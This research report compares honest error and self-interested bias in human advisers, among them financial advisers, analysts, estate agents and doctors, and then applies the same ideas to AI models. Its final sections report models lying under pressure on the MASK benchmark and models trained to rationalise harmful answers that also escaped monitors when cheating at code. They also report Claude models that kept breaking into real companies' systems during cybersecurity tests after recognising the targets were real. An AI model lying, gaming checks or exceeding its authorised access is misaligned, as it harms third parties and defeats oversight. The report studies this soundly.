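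The true average had to be 50%. Participants who expected to persuade someone estimated 62% on average, and the others 58%. Expecting to persuade someone therefore accounted for about a third of the first group's overconfidence. The difference was only just statistically significant and depended on one participant in the other group, who had estimated 5%. A follow-up with 400 people found a slightly larger difference, which makes a chance result less likely.

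Those who expected to persuade then received a hint about their result that was right three times in four. A better hint made some people more confident than others with the same true result. In the interviews, people could say only how likely they thought they were to be in the top two. For every extra percentage point of private confidence, interviewers raised their own estimate by about 0.3 points, partly because confident people gave higher figures and apparently also because of their manner. Most people also exaggerated their private estimate, which was often already too high.

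A listener who could compare someone's past claims with the results might learn to discount them. These experiments cannot show whether people do this, because none gave the listener an adviser's track record. The interviewers met each person once, and Chung and Harbaugh's clients were anonymously paired with a new consultant each round. After a lie, those clients wrongly ignored advice in 15% of the following rounds, compared with 8% after the truth. Such a reaction, if it is real, penalises the next adviser for what the last one did. (Chung and Harbaugh warn that the figures are noisy.)

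In a third of their sessions, Schwardmann and van der Weele taught the interviewers to spot signs of lying. These interviewers seemed to respond to people's true results rather than their confidence. But the hints were by chance unevenly distributed in these sessions, and a few unusual cases affected the estimates, so this is not good evidence that training works.

### Advisers who come to believe their own case

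A doctor who recommends surgery has to judge the treatment as well as her own ability. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested whether having to argue for a position changes beliefs about the outside world. They surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare, then privately answered questions with cash prizes for accuracy.

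One motion regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for their country in the Schengen area, Europe's zone of passport-free travel. Across all the motions, debaters on the proposing side rated factual claims that helped their side as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than opposing debaters did. They were also 5.9 percentage points more confident that the proposing side would win most of the debates in other rooms. The side they argued had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities.

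These gaps persisted after an hour of debate, in which both sides heard the same arguments. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, while the gap in confidence widened to about 8. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no statistically significant effect. More experienced debaters showed a smaller shift in their factual beliefs, but not in their confidence in their side. The gaps seem to arise partly because debaters came up with more arguments for their own side and did not account for having searched harder for those arguments.

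In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar bias in how people seek information. Participants who expected to persuade others that they had done well on a test were more likely to overestimate their scores. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in a way that brought more favourable feedback. Their extra confidence then made them more persuasive. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' review of earlier experiments, the average effect on beliefs was small, at 0.65 of a correct answer on a scale from 0 to 31.

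That review includes two experiments on paid financial advice. In one by Chen and Gesche (2017), with 99 participants, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves than advisers who did not. In the other, Gneezy and co-authors (2020) had 900 online workers review investments either before or after learning which one carried a commission. The share who believed the client would prefer the commissioned investment differed by 34 percentage points between the two groups. It was presumably higher among those who knew about the commission before their review, although the labels in Schwardmann and colleagues' table indicate the opposite.

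The effects among debaters were about a fifth as large as the average in the laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that experimenters may choose topics on which people persuade themselves easily, and that journals may favour large effects. The debaters had only 15 minutes with each position, so these results can't show what years of earning the same fee would do to a doctor's beliefs.

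### Opinions that come from preferences

In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser can have both a preference bias b and a different prior mean μ, but the two are independent. If a fee also changes what a doctor believes, μ will rise with b. Doctors who earn fees will then tend to be what Che and Kartik call zealots, advisers who expect the evidence to support what they already want.

A new calculation with their model assumes that a fee gives a doctor a bias of b = 0.5 and also persuades her a little, so that μ = 0.2 instead of 0. Both variances are 1, everyone sees any signal she finds, and effort e lowers her payoff by e². If the patient decides, this self-persuasion reduces his expected loss from 0.875 to 0.84, because the doctor searches harder for evidence that she expects to support her. If she decides, his expected loss rises from 1.125 to 1.33, because she now acts on a mistaken belief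 as well as the fee. Self-persuasion therefore strengthens the case for taking her advice over letting her decide. However, the model assumes that she looks for evidence impartially. If she searches as Soldà and colleagues' participants did, the patient may lose the small benefit of her extra effort.

Self-persuasion also makes it harder to tell differences of opinion from differences of preference. A doctor who has persuaded herself that surgery is best would choose it for her own knee, just as the advisers in Chen and Gesche's experiment chose for themselves the investment they earned a commission on. Her choice would suggest an honest difference of opinion, even though her pay had caused her opinion. The same problem arises when researchers examine financial advisers' own portfolios.

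Removing the fee may not remove the belief that came with it. In the example, the doctor would still want 0.1 more surgery than the patient after seeing a signal. If the order of information matters, as Gneezy and co-authors' experiment suggests, it would be better for advisers to record their judgment before they learn how they will be paid. This is practical for a one-off assessment but not for a surgeon who already knows what her hospital pays for.

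To measure how much of an adviser's bias comes from her pay and how much from her initial beliefs, an experiment would have to vary the two independently and have every group give advice. Schwardmann and van der Weele varied both, but the participants with no reason to persuade never gave interviews, so the experiment can't show how two people with the same belief and different incentives would have advised the same listener.

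## Field studies of financial advisers, analysts and doctors

Researchers can rarely control an adviser's pay outside the laboratory, so they look for decisions she makes under different incentives than when she advises. Several studies examine what advisers do with their own money or property, since an adviser whose advice is honestly mistaken should make the same mistake for herself.

### Financial advisers' own portfolios

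Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invest their own money just as they advise their clients to. This suggests that commissions may not fully explain why clients end up in expensive funds, even though many advisers charge clients nothing directly and live on commissions from the funds they sell.

The working-paper version, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2018), used records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who had personal accounts at their own firm. These advisers could recommend any mutual fund, and Canadian law did not oblige them to put their clients' interests first.

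| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the funds they bought, by return over the past year | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
| Share of money in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Yearly turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Yearly fund expenses | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Yearly return relative to passive benchmarks, after all fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

The difference in the last row is not statistically significant, and it includes the commissions that advisers earn on their own purchases. Without those commissions, the advisers would have done worse than their clients.

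Experts tend to buy a cheap product when they know it is as good as an expensive one. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research in which pharmacists and chefs were less likely to pay extra for national brands. The advisers showed no such preference for cheap index funds, although more than half of the 100 largest Canadian fund families offered a passive option.

To check whether clients had just chosen advisers who shared their tastes, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked at clients whose adviser died, retired or left the industry. Most of those who stayed with the firm moved together to the same new adviser. Before the move, about 5% of a client's purchases coincided with a purchase by the old adviser and 1% with one by the new adviser. After the move, the overlap with the new adviser more than quadrupled, so the advisers influenced what their clients bought.

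Two findings suggest that advisers did not hold expensive funds only as a sales technique, so that they could tell clients they owned them too. First, more than 400 advisers in the sample stopped advising, and nearly 90% of them kept their accounts and went on buying funds that were about as expensive, compared with similar funds, as before. Second, advisers would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying their clients' portfolios exactly. If they had only wanted to impress clients, they would have had no reason to choose worse funds than their clients held.

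These are averages, so some advisers may still knowingly put themselves first. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, although most invested much as their clients did. The two firms also represent only about 5% of their part of the Canadian market.

The cost of advisers' beliefs to their clients is harder to estimate. Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by the returns on their own portfolios and found that clients of the top tenth earned 1.6 percentage points more a year than clients of the bottom tenth. Part of this gap may be luck, since advisers and clients who hold the same funds in the same years earn similar returns. Luck matters less for fees. Clients of the advisers with the most expensive portfolios paid 0.26 percentage points more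 a year in fees than clients of those with the cheapest.

### Bankers and estate agents as home owners

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American banks sold large numbers of securities backed by home loans. If the people who handled these securities knew house prices were about to collapse, they were knowingly selling bad investments. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for signs of this knowledge in those workers' own home purchases.

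"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" sampled 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securitisation industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their homes through public records. It did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

The managers did not behave like people who expected a crash. Adding up the yearly rates for 2004 to 2006, a calculation made for this report, gives about 29 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 home owners among the managers, compared with 22 among the analysts and 20 among the lawyers. The managers also disposed of fewer homes, about 9 per 100 owners, compared with 13 for the analysts and 11 for the lawyers. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for age and for already owning several homes, the managers clearly bought more than the analysts in 2005,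 but they did not differ significantly from the lawyers in any of the three years.

Cheng and colleagues compared the returns from each group's home purchases and sales between 2000 and 2010 with the returns from keeping the homes they had at the start. They estimate that, on this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. Managers at firms that issued the securities did about 6 points worse than managers at firms that invested in them, so the sellers showed no sign of knowing more than the buyers.

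Among managers who bought homes, average income was 37% higher in the boom than in the years before it, so perhaps they just had more money to spend. But if they had expected their bonuses to stop, they should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Instead, the average price rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, though the income data are noisy.

A manager could also have been optimistic about house prices in general while knowing that many of the loans in his securities were bad. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate beliefs about subprime lending, which is lending to people with poor credit. They also could not see whether the managers had bet against housing in other ways. Their evidence that managers did not foresee a general crash is therefore much stronger than their evidence that managers did not know about bad loans.

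Estate agents, however, do treat themselves better than their clients. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for observable differences. Han and Hong (2014) cite a 2005 study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas that found the same pattern.

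Agents' commissions would explain this. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price. On a $300,000 house, an extra 3.7% is $11,100. She gets about $170 of that if the house belongs to a client, which is little reward for another week or more of work, but she keeps all of it if the house is her own. An agent who sincerely thought a quick sale was best would sell her own house quickly too.

However, agents' houses may be better in ways the records miss, and some clients may need to move sooner than agents do. Clients can also get poor results from agents who have the right motives but little skill. Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) analysed 10.4 million listings and found that houses listed by inexperienced agents were less likely to sell, especially during the housing bust.

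### Beliefs that come from the job

Advisers who make the same choices for themselves that they recommend to others may still have convinced themselves of something because it was profitable to believe, like some participants in the experiments. Cheng and colleagues accept that badly designed pay may have distorted the managers' beliefs, and say their tests cannot show whether it did. The poor results of managers at the issuing firms fit this explanation, but optimists may also have been more likely to take those jobs.

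The timing of a belief can help show whether incentives created it. If commissions had created the Canadian advisers' taste for expensive funds, the advisers' own portfolios should have changed when they started earning commissions. Linnainmaa and colleagues could check this for advisers who had previously been clients. The funds they bought ranked at the 67th percentile of past returns before they became advisers and at about the 64th afterwards, and their yearly fund expenses fell by 0.13 percentage points.

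This suggests that the job did not create their beliefs, but some of these people may already have worked for the firm in another role, and they may have been following someone else's advice when they were clients. The advisers who left the industry are weaker evidence of where the belief came from, because a belief that began with a commission can persist after the commission ends.

Pay can also determine who gives advice without changing what any adviser believes. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that a firm with poor incentives might hire advisers who sincerely believe in expensive products. The advisers would then be honest, and the conflict of interest would be between the firm and its clients. The researchers doubt this happened in their sample, because the advisers were franchisees whom the firms barely screened.

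The market could still have a similar effect. Advisers with more than 100 clients had a 98.9% chance of staying in business each year, compared with 81.2% for those with five or fewer. Clients did not reward advisers who held cheaper funds. If anything, advisers with expensive, poorly diversified portfolios had more clients.

### Analysts who give two opinions

Stock analysts publish both recommendations to buy or sell a stock and forecasts of the company's earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, compared the two to separate honest optimism from strategy. An analyst who is too optimistic about a company should both recommend its stock too warmly and forecast its earnings too high. An analyst who wants to attract small investors or please the company's managers may inflate the recommendation but keep the forecast modest.

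Malmendier and Shanthikumar find that strategic distortion is common and related to measures of the analysts' conflicts of interest. So the analysts, unlike the Canadian advisers, often seem to know that their recommendations are too positive.

An honest analyst could also combine a modest forecast with a strong recommendation, because a company with mediocre earnings can still be a good investment if its stock is cheap enough. A single such combination is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty. The link to conflicts of interest is stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason for honest judgments about cheap stocks to vary with those conflicts.

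An analyst's earnings forecast may not be honest either. Company managers like to report earnings above what analysts expected, so an analyst who wants to please them has a reason to forecast too low. In *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, Li and Xing (2019) found that analysts who combined a relatively high recommendation with a relatively low forecast for the same company on the same day made less accurate forecasts for that company. If these analysts were reporting what they believed, it is hard to see why their forecasts would be less accurate than other analysts'. The gap between the recommendation and the forecast can therefore be a sign that an analyst is being strategic, though it doesn't show what she really thinks.

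Li and Xing also found that analysts who had done this in the previous year were more likely to stay at their firm or avoid demotion. So the incentive comes partly from the employer.

Analysts might reveal their beliefs more accurately in private advice to favoured clients than in public recommendations. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?* (Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu, 2024) cites earlier research in which analysts gave useful information to fund managers they knew. If an analyst publicly recommended a stock but privately warned those managers against it, her public advice could hardly be an honest mistake.

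### Doctors who describe what they would do

Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, spends far more per patient in some regions than in others. NBER's *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014) gives a range from under $7,000 to nearly $14,000 after adjustment for local prices, and reports that differences in illness and income do not explain the variation. Doctors in high-spending regions might provide more treatment because they earn more by doing so, or because they have more faith in it.

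Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, asked cardiologists and primary care doctors how they would treat imaginary patients. Of the 999 cardiologists they approached, 614 replied. The doctors also answered questions about their pay and the pressures of their practice. In a separate survey, Medicare patients said how much treatment they would want. Cutler and colleagues then compared the answers with spending in 74 regions that cover about half of Medicare's patients.

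Cutler and colleagues call doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended more intensive care than clinical guidelines support, and "comforters" if they consistently recommended palliative care for the very ill. How common each type was in a region, together with how often doctors asked patients to come back for routine visits, explained about 60% of the regional variation in end-of-life spending. Patients' preferences explained much less. Cutler and colleagues estimate that doctors' beliefs that clinical evidence doesn't support account for 35% of Medicare's end-of-life spending and 12% of its total spending.

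Spending figures alone could not have shown whether doctors differed in opinion or in preference. In Cutler and colleagues' model, a doctor who overrates an operation may harm some patients while expecting to help them, and a doctor who wants the fees could treat exactly the same patients.

Several findings count against money as the main cause. Medicare's payment rates do not vary greatly between regions, and only a small fraction of doctors reported recent decisions made purely for financial reasons. Doctors' answers to the financial and organisational questions explained little beyond what their answers about the imaginary cases already did. Pressure to satisfy patients or referring doctors had a modest effect.

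But the imaginary cases may not measure belief alone. Cutler and colleagues assume that a doctor's answer reflects any revenue the treatment would bring in. They attribute the variation to beliefs largely because the incentives they could measure explain so little of it, but doctors may not notice or admit how much money influences them. Money could also explain some of the variation among doctors who are paid similar rates, because some may respond to the same fee more than others do.

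Cutler and colleagues also had to compare regional averages, because they could not link doctors to their own patients. In 2016, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams instead followed Medicare patients who moved between regions. They attributed about half of the regional differences in spending to the supply of care and half to the patients. Cutler and colleagues regard their results as consistent with this, but the study of movers cannot separate doctors' beliefs from their financial motives.

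### What a remedy would have to change

Governments have mostly treated poor financial advice as a problem of incentives. Australia banned commissions and similar payments in 2012, and Britain banned commissions in 2013. In 2016 the US Department of Labor completed a rule requiring advisers on retirement accounts to put clients' interests first. The US Council of Economic Advisers had estimated in 2015 that ending conflicts of interest would raise returns on these accounts by one percentage point a year.

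Linnainmaa and colleagues expect such rules to achieve less than policymakers hope, because an adviser who already invests her clients' money as she invests her own has no reason to change. They base this prediction on how advisers behaved while earning commissions, so it is not evidence that a ban has failed.

A ban on commissions might help even the clients of sincere advisers. On one common type of fund in the Canadian sample, the fund company typically paid the adviser 5% of the purchase and then 0.5% a year. Without these payments the fund could charge less, although the adviser would presumably have to bill the client instead. If commissions now favour advisers who believe in expensive funds, a ban could also change who stays in the business over time.

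A client who learns about a commission may become more cautious, but a sincere adviser can truthfully reply that she owns the same funds. Her owning them is not evidence of whether they are good.

Better training would not fix the problem that Levitt and Syverson identified, since estate agents already know how to get a higher price. A different contract might help. If the agent in the earlier example received a tenth of every dollar above $300,000, the extra $11,100 would earn her $1,110 instead of $170. But the threshold would be hard to set, because she knows better than the client what the house should fetch.

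Mistaken beliefs call for better education or screening, as Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest. They caution that regulators would have to decide what good advice is, which would limit investors' choices, and that licensing requirements could make advice more expensive by keeping people out of the profession.

It is also unclear how well education would work. The advisers preferred active management despite published evidence against it, and many of the doctors recommended care beyond existing guidelines, so making the evidence available was evidently not enough to persuade them.

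The advisers also learned little from their own losses. Linnainmaa and colleagues followed new advisers for up to ten years and found no clear trend in how much they chased returns, how well they diversified or what fees they paid. This is not very surprising, because the losses are hard to see from year to year. The clients' average shortfall before some transaction fees was 3.1% a year, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points over the whole period. A rough new calculation puts the standard error for a single year at about 3.5 points, so an adviser could easily mistake the shortfall for bad luck. A firm or regulator that pooled many years of accounts could show her that it was more than bad luck, if she accepted the benchmark.

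## Tests of AI models and reports of incidents

Researchers who study human advisers have to infer the advisers' beliefs from what the advisers buy for themselves or say in surveys. AI models are easier to question. Each session starts with no memory of the last, so a tester can ask a model the same thing hundreds of times and can change a single circumstance between sessions.

### Lying and being wrong

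A patient who learns that a doctor said something false may not know whether the doctor lied or was mistaken. AI developers have often failed to separate the two when testing honesty, because their questions measure only whether a model's answers are true. As a result, a model that knows more looks more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) scores honesty and accuracy separately.

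The test by Ren and colleagues has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the American poverty rate in 2020. In each example, one prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally three times, with two indirect questions added if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts counts as an error. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, or say something true while lying.

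The share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 45%. The more capable models tended to hold correct beliefs in over 70% of the examples. The same model gives a different answer when nobody is pressing it, so these lies are not errors about the subject. They look more like a difference of preference, though much of that preference comes from whoever writes the prompt. The model is like a doctor whose clinic has told her what to say and who might speak differently in another job.

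Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o follow-up questions meant to take it out of its role. Its answers about whether it had lied matched the researchers' labels in 84% of cases. Adding an instruction to be honest raised the honesty scores of two older Llama models by 12% and 9%, which prevented some lies but left many. Models that favoured honesty more when choosing between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report, also lied less. This is some evidence that models have preferences of their own, although it is only a correlation across models.

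Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The lower honesty scores may partly reflect how the test counts lies. It counts a lie only when a model has a consistent belief, and larger models have consistent beliefs more often. For example, two models might each lie in half the cases where they have a consistent belief. If one has such a belief in 60% of the examples and the other in 90%, their lie rates will be 30% and 45%.

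The scoring is also imperfect. Another AI model classifies what each answer asserts, and its labels matched hand labels in 86% of 150 cases. That is accurate enough to distinguish Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Grok 2, but not models whose scores differ by a point or two. The tested models all date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not describe current ones.

### Models in the adviser's role

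MASK does not express the pressure on a model as a number like the bias b, and nobody acts on what the model says. An experiment closer to Cai and Wang's would tell a model the true state, give it a stated bias and let a decision maker respond to its report.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, study messages between AI models in a different kind of game. Pairs of small models played for ten rounds, and in each round both models chose between two actions. The games ranged from conflict to shared interests. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each player could send one sentence before every round. Players switched actions between rounds 64% of the time without messages and 19% of the time with them.

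Both players knew the payoffs and neither had private information about the state, so their messages concerned what they intended to do. The results therefore can't show whether a model would exaggerate what it knows, but they do show a difficulty in testing for it. When it could not send messages, one of the four models switched actions every round in 92% of its runs, and such switching persisted even in games where one action is better whatever the other player does. If a model responds this poorly to its incentives, its messages may not reveal much about its preferences.

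For a model that responds to incentives, a tester could vary the stated bias and the quality of the information independently, which the experiments with human advisers did not manage to do. If the model acts on a bias of 0.1 and expects its audience to believe its reports, it should add about 0.1 to each one. If it trusts its information too much, its reports should be too high in high cases and too low in low ones. But because the bias is stated in the prompt, the test would only show how the model plays an assigned part, and the preferences it acquired in training might be different.

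### Consistent errors and random ones

A model may also give different answers to the same question for no apparent reason. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure how much of a model's error comes from such inconsistency. For a numerical answer, the standard formula is

expected squared error = (average answer − right answer)² + variance of the answers

The first part is the squared *bias* in the statistical sense. If the right treatment for a knee is 0.5, an AI that always recommends 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.01, all of it from bias. An AI that recommends 0.4 and 0.6 equally often has the same expected loss, all of it from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share that comes from variance *error-incoherence*.

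Statistical bias in an AI's answers does not show whether the errors come from its opinions or its preferences. An AI that favours surgery because of a fee, one that overrates surgery and one that trusts a faulty scan may each give the same wrong answer every time. If variance makes up a small share of an AI's error, that therefore shows only that the error is consistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Those questions are also harder, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent but about as accurate.

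As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

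Hägele and colleagues predict from results like these that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, they believe that training had not rewarded the wrong thing for the tasks they used, so little in the tests would have pushed the models toward a wrong answer. They worry that where training does reward the wrong thing, consistent bias will come to dominate as models improve.

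The measure also can't distinguish deliberate failures from accidental ones if both are rare. If each attempt either passes or fails, and a model fails a fraction q of them, its squared bias is q² and its variance is q(1 − q). These add up to q, so the share due to variance is 1 − q. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in ten would therefore count as 90% incoherent, and so would a model that failed by accident just as often.

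*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that even a very high share of variance in a model's errors would not rule out goals contrary to its user's interests. It adds that the study in effect assumes away models that scheme to deceive people. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments do not establish the study's conclusion. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors, replies that he expects measured trends to predict the errors of very capable systems better than thought experiments do. He also thinks a model with almost no bias would be much better to have, even if its errors were highly incoherent. That view is reasonable for a model whose failures are independent slips, but less reassuring for one that causes harm only in certain situations, which a test may not include.

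Averaging an AI's answers reduces inconsistency, whatever its cause, but not bias. In the study, averaging several of o4-mini's answers reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Suppose an AI's recommendations are 0.1 too high on average and have a standard deviation of 0.2. A patient who follows a single recommendation has an expected loss of 0.05, compared with 0.014 for a patient who follows the average of ten.

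This is a reason to ask an AI for advice rather than let it act by itself. A patient can collect ten recommendations before acting, but an AI that acts by itself usually cannot undo one operation and try another. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about AI agents whose actions are irreversible.

### Confidence and accuracy

An adviser is *well calibrated* if her stated probabilities match how often she is right. To test an AI's calibration, researchers collect the answers it gave with, say, 90% confidence and count how many were correct. If only 60% were, the AI is overconfident, like the doctor who trusts her scans too much.

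One way to score a stated probability is to square the difference between it and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An AI that says 90% and is right 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9², or 0.33. If it said 60%, the penalty would be 0.24. Overconfidence therefore adds 0.09, the square of the gap between 90% and 60%.

Inconsistent answers can reveal overconfidence even if nobody knows which answer is right. Suppose an AI answers each yes-or-no question many times and always claims 90% confidence, but says yes in 60% of its attempts and no in 40%. At most 60% of its answers can be correct. Consistent answers don't show that an AI's confidence is justified, because it may give the same wrong answer every time.

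Hägele and colleagues asked the frontier models to assign a probability to each option in the multiple-choice questions, so a model could express doubt. But their incoherence measure concerns the source of a model's errors, and a low score does not mean that the model is well calibrated.

An AI could also know how reliable it is and still claim to be more reliable. The agents in *The Confidence Game* do this to win tasks. To detect it, a tester could adapt MASK, the method of Ren and colleagues, and ask for the AI's confidence twice, once when nothing depends on the answer and once when a high figure would get the AI a task. If both figures are too high, the AI has probably misjudged itself. If only the second is too high, the AI is probably exaggerating to get the task. MASK does not currently test for this because it scores which fact a model asserts, not how sure the model says it is.

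### Judging intent from written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers use this text to judge whether a model meant to do what it did.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer for a user. An automated system makes small changes to harmless instructions and keeps revising them, based on the agent's behavior, until the agent does something unsafe. In one group of tasks, the system got Claude 4.5 Haiku to act unsafely for up to 72.5% of the starting instructions. This figure is a poor guide to how often the agent acts unsafely in ordinary use, because the system was searching for failures.

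Jones and colleagues count an action only if it is part of a coordinated effort towards a harmful result. They exclude general mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save". They use the agent's reasoning to tell the two apart, but call it an imperfect proxy because it may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

In the main example from Jones and colleagues, a user wants an account with restricted access, and the agent weakens a security setting for the whole computer. The agent does this deliberately, but only because it misreads an ambiguous instruction as requiring the change. It would presumably have left the setting alone if it had known what the user wanted. Jones and colleagues call this a failure of goal alignment, but by the definitions used for human advisers it is closer to a mistaken belief, since the agent did not intend the harm.

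Stated reasoning can also make a preference look like a mistake. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to follow a set of rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. For comparison, they gave the original model the same rewards without teaching it the rules.

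The original model's rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. The models that had learned the rules were at 60% by then, but had almost caught up after 120 steps. By that point, the reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model's reasoning included such an argument before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often contained no justification.

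The training had rewarded the models' harmful answers but not their reasoning, and the arguments appeared along with the answers. Similarly, the debaters in Schwardmann and colleagues' study came to believe the side they had to argue. A grader who took the models' reasoning at face value would wrongly conclude that the models had misunderstood their rules.

Khursheed and colleagues then reminded the models of their rules, either in the instructions or at the start of the reasoning. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers close to its original level. This is better evidence about motive than the reasoning alone, because a model that had only forgotten or misread a rule should improve when reminded of it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the model could still have misinterpreted the rules after the reminders. It also comes from one small model that researchers had deliberately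 trained to misbehave.

Khursheed and colleagues also used MASK. Training on the rules at first reduced lying on MASK's factual questions, but the rate returned almost to its original level in the final stage. The training that rewarded harmful answers then barely increased lying in these models, compared with the original model. So a model can learn to break one rule without becoming much less honest about facts.

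Both studies rely on the model writing something informative. Khursheed and colleagues also ran an experiment that rewarded cheating on programming tasks. AI monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by the models that had learned the rules than by the original model. A grader may therefore miss misconduct most often in the models with the best explanations for it.

### Real break-ins during Anthropic's tests

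Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. The usual concern is that a model will behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. But in three incidents at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the company's models mistook real computer systems for part of a test and broke into them.

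Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to find a secret hidden on a fictional network. The prompt said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Neither company knew this, so people and models started from the same false belief.

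| Model | Runs | What it concluded about its target | What it did then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Eventually, that it was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | That it might be real, then that it was simulated | Continued |
| An internal research model | 1 | At first that it was simulated, later that it was real | Stopped |

In five of the six runs, the model correctly concluded that its target was real, but it stopped in only one of those five. Four of the five involved the same model and company, so they are not independent evidence.

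Correcting the belief that the target was simulated was not enough to stop Claude Opus 4.7. It may also have falsely believed that it had permission to attack a real company. In two of the four runs, the transcripts show it reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic says more generally that models that recognised a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but this is an inference about motive. Claude Opus 4.7 may instead have cared more about finishing the task than about the company, and accepted whatever explanation let it continue.

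The evidence for a mistaken belief is stronger for Claude Mythos 5. Early in its run, it wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. It published malicious software that 15 real systems installed and ran, and it took those systems for scripted parts of the exercise.

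If we believe the model's reasoning, it would have stopped had it known the truth. But it had put a lot of effort into publishing the software, and it took every ambiguous sign as support for the conclusion that let it continue. Anthropic says that the model's behaviour fell short of ideal whatever it believed. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training that rewards breaking rules could be one cause of such incidents, though they trained and tested gpt-oss-20b, not Claude.

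Only the internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. It had already scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broken into one company's system. This is the clearest case of a correct belief changing what a model did, but it does not show that the model gave enough weight to the harm it might cause.

Suppose finishing the exercise is worth 1 to an AI, and it continues if the expected harm is smaller than that. The evidence supports a 10% chance that the target is a real company, and attacking a real company should count as a loss of 50. The expected harm is then 5, so a careful AI would stop. An overconfident AI that puts the chance at 1% expects a harm of only 0.5 and continues. A well-calibrated AI that counts the loss as 5 instead of 50 also expects a harm of 0.5 and continues. These last two AIs would both stop if they were certain that the target was real.

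If an AI stops only when it has proof that the target is real, we can't tell whether it had been too confident that the target was not real or had undervalued the harm. A tester could learn more by telling the AI the probability that the target is real. If the tester said 10% and both kinds of AI accepted that figure, the overconfident one would stop and the one that undervalued the harm would continue.

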